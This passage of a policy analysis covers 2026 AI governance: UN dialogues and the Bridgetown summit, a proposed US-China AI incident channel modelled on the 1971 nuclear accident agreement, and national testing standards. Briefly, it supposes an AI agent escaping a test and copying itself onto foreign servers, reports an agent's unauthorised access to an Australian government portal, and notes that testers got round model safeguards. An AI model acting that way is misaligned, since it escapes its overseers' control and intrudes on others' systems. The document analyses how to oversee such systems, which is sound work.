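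Guterres later claimed that 111 of these countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true. It would leave only 52 delegations with earlier experience, yet well over 50 of the 87 countries on the New Delhi list must have attended, because only about 30 UN members missed the meeting. He may have meant the older initiatives that the advisory body counted in 2024. Even so, the meeting clearly reached governments that the G7 and the early summits had not.

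The programme had four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the gaps between countries in access and capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Guterres opened with his own priorities and put safety first. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes him as arguing that "safety travels with the technology" if countries align on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility.

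The co-chairs then wrote a summary in their own name, so no government had to accept its wording. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI holds real promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Lasting gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them will take sustained investment.
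- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Safety took up a quarter of the programme, but none of the four points mentions testing frontier models, reporting incidents or keeping AI under human control. Guterres's opening priority therefore did not become an area of convergence, at least not in any specific form. It is hard to tell whether governments disagreed about safety or cared more about other things. With 163 delegations meeting for two days, the points most likely to be included were those that no delegation objected to.

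Aneja and Gupta (2026) noted in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance also hardly came up. The United States stayed outside the meeting or at its edges, which they considered an important political signal. They did not want Washington to lead the process, but they doubted that the process could bypass a country whose policies influence so many others.

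Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, credited the organisers with consulting widely. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. They complained mainly that the UN has no authority to turn a dialogue into commitments it can enforce, although researchers and campaigners had already documented most of the harms under discussion. They also thought participants talked about concentrated power and corporate responsibility without identifying who was responsible. For the next meeting, they want clearer expectations of companies and governments, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines.

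It would be easier to agree with them if these demands did not pull against their regret about American absence.

 

A government that already calls a non-binding dialogue an overreach is unlikely to return for one with enforcement powers. Aneja and Gupta also criticise the assumption that more access to AI is always good for poorer countries. Many of those countries' governments disagree with them, and the Group of 77 had insisted on capacity-building at every stage.

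Five coalitions raised more practical complaints in the civil society report. They found women and Indigenous Peoples poorly represented and saw few chances for direct exchange with governments. They asked for help with visas and for organisers to settle panel changes at least two weeks ahead. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at an event during the same week concluded that the UN had created places to talk but had not shown how contributions affected the outcome. Participants will be able to judge whether theirs did by comparing the agenda of the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, with what they asked for in Geneva.

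### The American objection

The United States called for the vote on the panel in February 2026. According to the UN's record of the meeting, its representative registered a "strong objection" with "sovereignty in mind" and described the panel and the Dialogue as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century.

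President Trump was blunter at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, where he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same remarks, he called AI "almost completely good" but said that "we have to watch it", so he seems to object to who would oversee AI rather than to oversight itself.

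Several governments replied in the Assembly. Spain's representative argued that AI creates an interdependence that requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, recalled the bloc's demand for a fair part in shaping the rules and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Mexico also regretted the call for a vote, and praised the balance of disciplines and regions on the list.

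The American argument that AI falls outside the UN's mandate is weak. The UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss anything within the Charter's scope and promote cooperation on economic and social matters. UN agencies have long helped to set technical rules for aviation and telecommunications. The United States itself brought AI to the Assembly in 2024, under an earlier administration. The panel can only publish, so it cannot regulate or stifle anything. If AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security, as the panel says it may be, it also falls within one of the core missions on the American list.

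The objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process is heading. In August 2025, the Assembly agreed to a panel and a yearly discussion. Thirteen months later, Guterres was urging states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, and two months after that he called for independent oversight of advanced models. A government that wants no international oversight has some reason to object at the start, when objecting is easy. But the work continues without the United States, which then has less influence over the result.

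### The Bridgetown summit and the proposed framework

During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown to make use of that attention.

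Guterres ended it by calling on states to develop, "within the next year", a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", in the words that Arab News quoted. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what it would include:

- safety measures that countries hold in common;
- similar methods of testing;
- clear standards and safeguards;
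- a minimum of transparency;
- evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models by independent bodies;
- help for every country in carrying all this out.

Guterres also wants governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

This is much closer to the concerns of Bletchley and Seoul than anything in the Geneva co-chairs' four points, but it is only a proposal. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, and the closing call came from the hosts, so a government's attendance does not count as joining an agreement.

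Guterres has tried to make the idea easy to accept. In his opening speech, he ruled out a single model for every country and asked instead for comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from incidents, as WAM (2026) reported. That description is more modest than the list, and Guterres has not settled whether he means oversight by each country's own authorities or by an international body. National oversight would fit what Gill described, but many countries have nobody able to do it. Gill noted that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. International oversight would solve that problem but face the American objection.

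The summit offered some evidence that smaller countries care about safety as well as access. In an interview there, Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay for the damage if one of its agents broke into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" for shutting off a company's models in an emergency, as a condition of buying the product. Access and development were also on the agenda, including a fund that Guterres has proposed for building capacity.

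Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, has publicly committed to the framework. Before the meeting, the UN expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend. Afterwards, the Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of promises from either country. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen earlier that month make American support unlikely, at least for anything with international oversight. China's position is harder to predict. It voted for the panel and regularly supports the UN's role, so it may well back a framework in principle, but it would probably be less willing to let outsiders evaluate Chinese models.

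The deadline is tight, because governments needed eleven months just to agree on how a panel and a yearly meeting would work, and neither places any duty on them. A framework for testing and oversight is much harder to agree on. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so he will not be in office to push for it. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that he intends to recommend that his successor pay particular attention to controlling AI. The New York Dialogue in May 2027, about halfway through the year, would be a natural place to discuss a draft.

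### Who would write the framework

Guterres has not named a body to negotiate the framework. If the General Assembly wrote it, a majority could adopt it over American opposition, as it did with the panel, but the result would be a recommendation that the most important government had already rejected. Negotiators could instead require unanimous agreement, which would make the framework more credible, but they might never finish it.

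The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, show the danger of requiring consensus. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where by practice a single objection can stop a decision. In March 2022, Russia held up the agenda, and delegates had to spend much of the session in informal talks. The consensus rule also affects proposals that nobody formally blocks, because negotiators drop whatever they expect even one state to refuse. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, states voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold extra consultations in New York, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The vote created another forum for talks, but it could not produce a treaty in Geneva. Guterres had asked for a binding ban by 2026. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit,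 according to the Berliner Zeitung, governments agreed only to keep talking until 2028.

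## Bilateral channels, above all between the United States and China

Only two governments can block a bilateral agreement, so bilateral talks avoid much of the difficulty of the Geneva weapons talks. They also let the two states discuss subjects they would never raise in front of the other 191 UN members.

Warnings are the clearest example, because a government that reports a runaway AI agent admits that a laboratory on its territory lost control of it, and may reveal security holes that are still open. Sending such a report to every UN member would be close to publishing it. Test methods are also hard to share widely. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains dangerous questions and answers, and it stops working once developers can train their models on it. Two governments can also make each other a very narrow promise, whereas an agreement in a large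 forum usually has to include something for everyone.

Small deals also suit the incentives of the two leading AI powers. In the earlier example where two states host every developer, a safety measure left each host 10 worse off even when both adopted it. The two powers would give up far less by warning each other about accidents than by holding back development, so they might exchange warnings without compensation from anyone else.

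### The talks under President Biden

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two governments published separate accounts and no joint text. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese account, which the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relayed from China's state radio, described the exchange as constructive but objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as a preliminary step and finds no concrete outcome in either account.

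A second round seemed likely that August, when China's foreign policy chief, Wang Yi, met the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing. China's press release pointed to another round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. It did not happen. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two countries had then gone more than two years without official talks on the subject. (Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.)

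In the meantime, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did agree on one point when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024: humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They again issued no joint document, but both governments recorded the commitment in their own written accounts, in nearly the same words.

The commitment is narrow and has no means of verification. Each side can still use AI in systems that detect an attack or recommend a response, and those systems could heavily influence a human decision. The commitment required nothing new of the United States, which had made the same promise in 2022 and had been urging China and Russia to match it. China had not made that promise before, though it may never have planned to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Still, the Lima commitment appears to be the only written one by both governments that rules out a particular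 use of AI.

### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the decision to restart government talks on AI appeared for a time only in the Chinese record of the summit. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said on 19 May, in reply to a question, that the two leaders had agreed to hold the talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

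The two sides' accounts were closer in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on the 20th for talks on AI, trade and investment. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. China's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, said publicly that the atmosphere had been good and that a working group would continue.

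During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments put this in writing. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost the same. Each provides for a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The channel therefore did not yet exist, but both governments had publicly promised to create it.

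The two sides did not quite agree on what to call the technology. The White House reported that the leaders would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or "SI", instead of AI. The Chinese text kept "AI", and the foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is harmless if both terms cover the same systems, but it could matter later if one side argues that an ordinary AI agent is not super intelligence and so falls outside the channel.

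The two militaries reached a separate understanding that they would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), which lists it apart from the AI channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the plan to speed up this work. A military AI accident might be handled through either the AI channel or the military one, and neither government has said which.

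Trump had expected little from the visit. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that before it began, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi used the visit to call for AI to stay under human control. A channel for reporting accidents can fit both positions because it does not require either country to change how it develops AI.

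### What Bessent expected and what Shenzhen produced

Bessent set out a larger agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would have gone further than the September texts, which contain nothing on testing before release. But these were only the US side's expectations, and Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

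Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention test methods, the incident channel or military AI. It also does not mention the dialogue's November exchange, unless the leaders' conversation counted as that exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested in September that it might.

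The American account was much more ambitious. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The first phrase would require a person to take part each time an AI-guided drone chose a target, while under the second it might be enough for a person to approve the operation at the start. Both militaries have reason to prefer the looser reading. The US Secretary of War had announced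 plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima one, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In Lima, both governments wrote down the same limit, whereas the evidence for Shenzhen is a television interview with one participant and a Chinese sentence about human control that is consistent with his account but does not confirm it.

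Trump gave yet another account after the trip, saying that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). In Shenzhen, however, he had warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He may see no contradiction, since an arrangement between two leaders is not global regulation, but he has not named a rule he would accept.

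The two leaders planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the December G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The summit had not taken place as of 5 December, so it could still produce the details that were missing after the Shenzhen meeting.

### How a notification mechanism works

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. An accident on one side could look like an attack to the other, which might have only minutes to find out which it was. On 30 September 1971 they signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which has nine short articles and took effect the same day. It is a useful model because it deals with events that neither government intends.

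It begins with a duty at home. Each side must maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, as it thinks necessary. The notification rules then work as follows:

- **Triggers.** Each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The same applies when warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when something interferes with those systems. Each side must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.
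- **Sender.** The duty falls on the government. For urgent messages it mainly uses the Direct Communications Link, the "hotline" that the two countries set up in 1963.
- **Contents.** The agreement prescribes no form. A separate agreement of 1988 did so for long-range missile tests: the notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, at least 24 hours ahead.
- **False alarms.** Unidentified objects on a radar screen are a reason to send a message, even if they turn out to be harmless. Either side may ask the other for information, and the two can hold consultations on how the agreement is working. There is no penalty for a mistaken notice.

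The last point is probably the cleverest part, because a state that had to be sure of the facts before sending a notice would usually send it too late. But a duty to report false alarms does not guarantee that states will report them. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty correctly judged the report to be an error, and Moscow did not tell Washington, although the agreement seems to cover such a case. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s.

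An AI version would need two triggers. A government would warn the other country on learning that an AI agent from its own territory had broken into systems there. It would also contact the other country if an AI system apparently from there was attacking its networks, to ask whether the attack was deliberate. According to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Tsinghua scholar worries about the second situation because a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack.

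Suppose an AI agent escapes during a test in California and starts copying itself onto servers in Shanghai. In a useful notice, the United States would tell China when the agent escaped, which systems it had reached, how to recognise it, whether it was still running and what the developer was doing to stop it. It would not need to share the model's weights or explain how the developer trained the model. If the traffic in Shanghai turned out to come from ordinary criminals, the United States would withdraw the notice and explain the error, which technical staff could review later.

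Governments will find it harder to notify each other of AI incidents than of nuclear ones. They keep custody of their own nuclear weapons, but private companies run frontier models and will usually be the first to notice that something has gone wrong, so the channel depends on each country getting its developers to report quickly. Attribution is also harder. A state that had ordered a cyberattack could send a notice blaming a runaway AI agent, and the recipient might have no way to check. This is a good reason to include technical evidence in a notice, and to make clear that a notice does not excuse the damage.

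The table compares the 1971 agreement with what the United States and China have made public.

| Question | Nuclear agreement of 1971 | AI channel by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a commitment in writing? | Yes, a signed agreement | Yes, a promise to establish the channel, in each government's own text |
| What triggers a notice? | Possible accidental detonations, unidentified objects, interference with warning systems, some missile launches | Not settled beyond the word "incidents" |
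| Who sends it? | The two governments, mainly by hotline when urgent | Not settled below the level of the two governments |
| What must it contain? | No fixed form until the 1988 rules on missile launches | Not settled |
| What happens after a false alarm? | Either side may ask for information; consultations by agreement | Not settled |

As soon as the White House published its text, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it did not specify the channel's triggers or contents. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) added that the text does not identify the agencies that will run the channel. Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as risks the two sides discussed, which gives some idea of the likely triggers. The governments may have agreed on more in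 private.

### Who would answer the phone

Choosing the agencies may be difficult. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to contact when something goes wrong, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. So far the Treasury, which does not test AI models, has largely handled the American side of the talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up.

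Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would work in subgroups. The routine work matters because officials who have already discussed small incidents are more likely to understand each other in a large one.

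Their precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks have lasted, but China cancelled a round in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In February 2023, when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel could fail in the same way when relations are bad and misunderstanding is most likely. A rule that incident warnings continue during political disputes would help, though a government could still break it to show anger.

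### What keeps the channel narrow

Chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer China, but they are not part of the AI talks. Greer said in New York that export controls were not part of the AI discussion. After the Washington summit he called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and again said that they were outside the talks. Bessent said that the most advanced American chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and that there had been few Chinese orders. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.

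Leaving chips out of the dialogue protects it from a dispute that could end it, but leaves the United States with little to offer in return for major concessions. China has complained about the chip restrictions since the Geneva talks, and it would probably not agree to slow its developers down while the United States was already slowing them by other means.

Sharing test methods raises a different suspicion. American officials, security agencies and AI companies accuse Chinese firms of systematic distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Beijing calls the accusations groundless and has threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies. A US laboratory that believes a competitor is copying its models will hesitate to let its government explain in detail how the models are tested. Sharing the general design of a test, but not its questions or results,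 would reduce the risk, though it would also make it harder for either side to check the other's work.

When American technology leaders called for slower AI development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fear-mongering". Trump called fears about AI's threat to humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media suspected a plan to help the United States. This mutual suspicion explains why neither government has proposed limits on development in the talks.

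The American fear of losing its lead also makes agreement harder. Bessent had warned that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race, and Trump said after Shenzhen that whoever wins SI wins. If winning matters that much, almost any limit looks like too great a sacrifice. Bessent also said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, which he called "dangerous". A Chinese official who sent a warning about a runaway agent might reasonably expect Washington to use it as further proof of that danger.

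Some Chinese experts would keep the US-China channel narrow. A Tsinghua scholar whose views were summarised in AI Safety in China considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic, and recommends exercises and exchanges on evaluation and terminology. An analyst in the state newspaper China Daily noted that Washington and Moscow cooperated on nuclear risks while competing fiercely, and suggested that the United States and China could do the same on AI-enabled crime, attacks by non-state groups and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Cold War comparison partly supports them, because the 1971 agreement did not have to wait for limits on the number of weapons, which came in separate and much longer negotiations.

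### Agreements between allies

Allies have made more detailed arrangements. On 1 April 2024, the British technology secretary and the US commerce secretary signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their new AI safety institutes. The institutes would work towards a common approach to testing, share information about models' capabilities and risks, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. Like the later memoranda, this one created no legal duty.

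The memorandum led to joint evaluations. In November 2024, the two institutes published one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards, which testers could get round in most cases. An evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. These tests also depended on the companies, which gave access voluntarily. Without the memorandum, the two governments would have found it harder to compare results from separate tests, and would probably have asked the companies for the same access twice.

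Britain and Canada followed in May 2024 by announcing a partnership that included staff secondments, and Britain and Singapore signed an agreement that November. Canada's 2026 memoranda with Australia and South Korea, described in the first section, are similar. These texts are more useful in practice than the US–China ones because the institutes already have people who test models and can compare findings.

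Bilateral channels are also vulnerable to politics. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with a name and mission that put less weight on safety. It continued to cooperate with its British counterpart, and a technology deal between the two countries that September included a partnership between the institutes. By December, however, American officials had reportedly paused the wider deal over trade disputes. When AI cooperation is part of a broader package, either side can suspend it for reasons unrelated to AI.

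Countries that trust each other reach bilateral AI safety agreements more easily, but they also need some of these agreements less. China could mistake an American AI accident for an act of war, while Britain is unlikely to. A short, reliable warning between the United States and China might therefore prevent more harm than a much longer memorandum between allies.

### Whether bilateral deals grow or take the place of something wider

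Agreements between two countries have sometimes grown into much wider ones. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a nuclear non-proliferation treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states then won changes, including an article on disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Nearly every country has since joined. A joint announcement on climate change by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping in November 2014 likewise helped prepare the 2015 Paris Agreement. Once the two most powerful states agree, other negotiators know what those two will accept.

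The allied memoranda also fit this pattern. Britain and the United States promised in 2024 to seek similar partnerships with other countries, and by November of that year their institutes belonged to an international network with ten members. Larger groups can also influence bilateral relations. Before the New York talks, the United States and China both signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, according to Domino Theory. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister on the sidelines.

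The argument against a bilateral deal is that it can satisfy the only states with the power to insist on a wider agreement. Trump's position suggests this danger, since he rejects "globalist regulation" but is willing to discuss guardrails with Xi. If the two leading powers can warn each other of accidents, they have less reason to accept a UN framework with independent oversight.

A channel between the United States and China would still leave other countries exposed to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews reported that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. The published plans for the US–China channel would not oblige either country to warn Australia about such an incident. Australia could negotiate its own channels, but connecting 20 states in pairs takes 190 agreements. A small country also has much less influence over the terms when it negotiates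 alone with the United States or China than when it negotiates as part of a group.

The 1971 agreement gives some support to both sides. Its model spread, but only through other bilateral agreements. France signed a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1976, Britain did so in 1977, and India and Pakistan made their own in 2007. No general treaty on nuclear weapons accidents followed. Governments did adopt a convention on early notification of accidents at civilian nuclear reactors in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive material across Europe. The convention was open to all states and took effect within weeks. The bilateral model was already 15 years old by then, and Chernobyl seems to have done more than that model to persuade governments.

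This makes it unlikely that the US–China channel will either grow into a wider agreement by itself or prevent one. Its secrecy is a more practical obstacle to growth. Washington and Beijing have not published the list of triggers or the form of a notice, so other countries cannot adopt the same ones. They could publish both and still keep every warning confidential.

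## Agreeing on common tests and safety standards

The United States and China could warn each other about a runaway AI agent without agreeing on how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to hold it back. A common safety standard does need that agreement. Most governments say they want safe AI, but a standard has to settle five more specific matters:

- the risk, which is the harm that governments want to prevent;
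- the test, which measures whether a model could cause that harm;
- the pass mark (or capability threshold), which separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones;
- the duty, which is what a developer must do when a model fails;
- the proof, which shows others that the developer ran the test and carried out the duty.

Governments that fear a model will help criminals shut down a power grid might choose 40 hacking tasks as a test and fail any model that solves more than ten. The developer of a failed model would have to delay its release until safeguards worked, and a government laboratory would repeat the test to confirm that they did. Two governments can share the fear but disagree about the tasks, the pass mark, the consequences of failing and the proof required. Leaving out one of these parts can also make the standard ineffective. Without a pass mark, for instance, a developer can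 report a terrible result and release the model anyway.

### How the EU, the United States and China compare

| | EU code of practice | US testing by agreement | Chinese rules for public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; hacking; harmful manipulation | Hacking in the 2026 executive order; national security more broadly in agreements with companies | 31 listed risks, mostly unlawful or politically unacceptable content, discrimination and violations of people's rights |
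| Test | Developers' own evaluations, plus outside evaluators with some exceptions | A classified hacking benchmark, plus evaluations by a government institute | Questions from a bank of at least 2,000 |
| Pass mark | Each developer sets its own in advance | The threshold for government review is classified | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Duty | Bring the risk down to an acceptable level or do not proceed | None; developers may offer access for up to 30 days | Complete an assessment before serving the public |
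| Proof | Reports to the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to the model | Government test results, largely unpublished | Assessment results filed with the regulator |

The EU bases its requirements on a binding law, the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

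AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that signatories to the code must define levels of risk in advance, in measurable terms and by what a model can do, so a company can't wait for the results before deciding what is acceptable. According to the commitments on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it must also use its own criteria to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. But the company chooses these criteria, as it does the thresholds under the Seoul commitments. The evaluation group METR offers a template in which the unacceptable level for hacking is a model that can carry out cyberattacks of a certain sophistication by itself, but developers are free to rewrite it.

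The duties are at least partly enforceable. A developer must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market. It has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Since 2 August 2026, the office has also been able to demand access to a model, order changes, have it withdrawn, or fine its provider up to 3% of global annual turnover. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the office's preferred first tool, so it will become clear how strict the rules are only when those talks fail.

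In the United States, developers take part in government testing by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

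A second American arrangement followed in June. Under President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

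Officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework for the reviews isn't classified but was still unpublished on 10 September. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) points out that the excluded models include the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

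There is a decent case for some secrecy because, as with biological tests, publishing the questions would help attackers and spoil the test. But other governments can't adopt a threshold they have never seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects on domestic grounds that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres with security clearance and federal funding check the work. That would improve the test without publishing it, but wouldn't help foreign governments much.

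China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or models that a company uses only internally. A technical document of February 2024, which later became a national standard, explains how to assess such a service. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from its test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer.

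China is the only one of the three with a public, numerical pass mark, but the number has little to do with frontier risks. A model could reliably avoid forbidden political topics and still be dangerous in the hands of a hacker. The same document also advises providers to be careful with AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it attaches no test or pass mark to that advice.

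Hacking is the most promising subject for a common standard because all three governments worry about it, but the United States has classified its hacking test.

### A network of government testers

Outside these national rules, government testers have been trying to agree on methods. Their International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to MeriTalk's *State, Commerce Launch International Network on AI Safety*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the same ten members as of July 2026. China set up a counterpart to these institutes in February 2025 but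 is not a member of the network.

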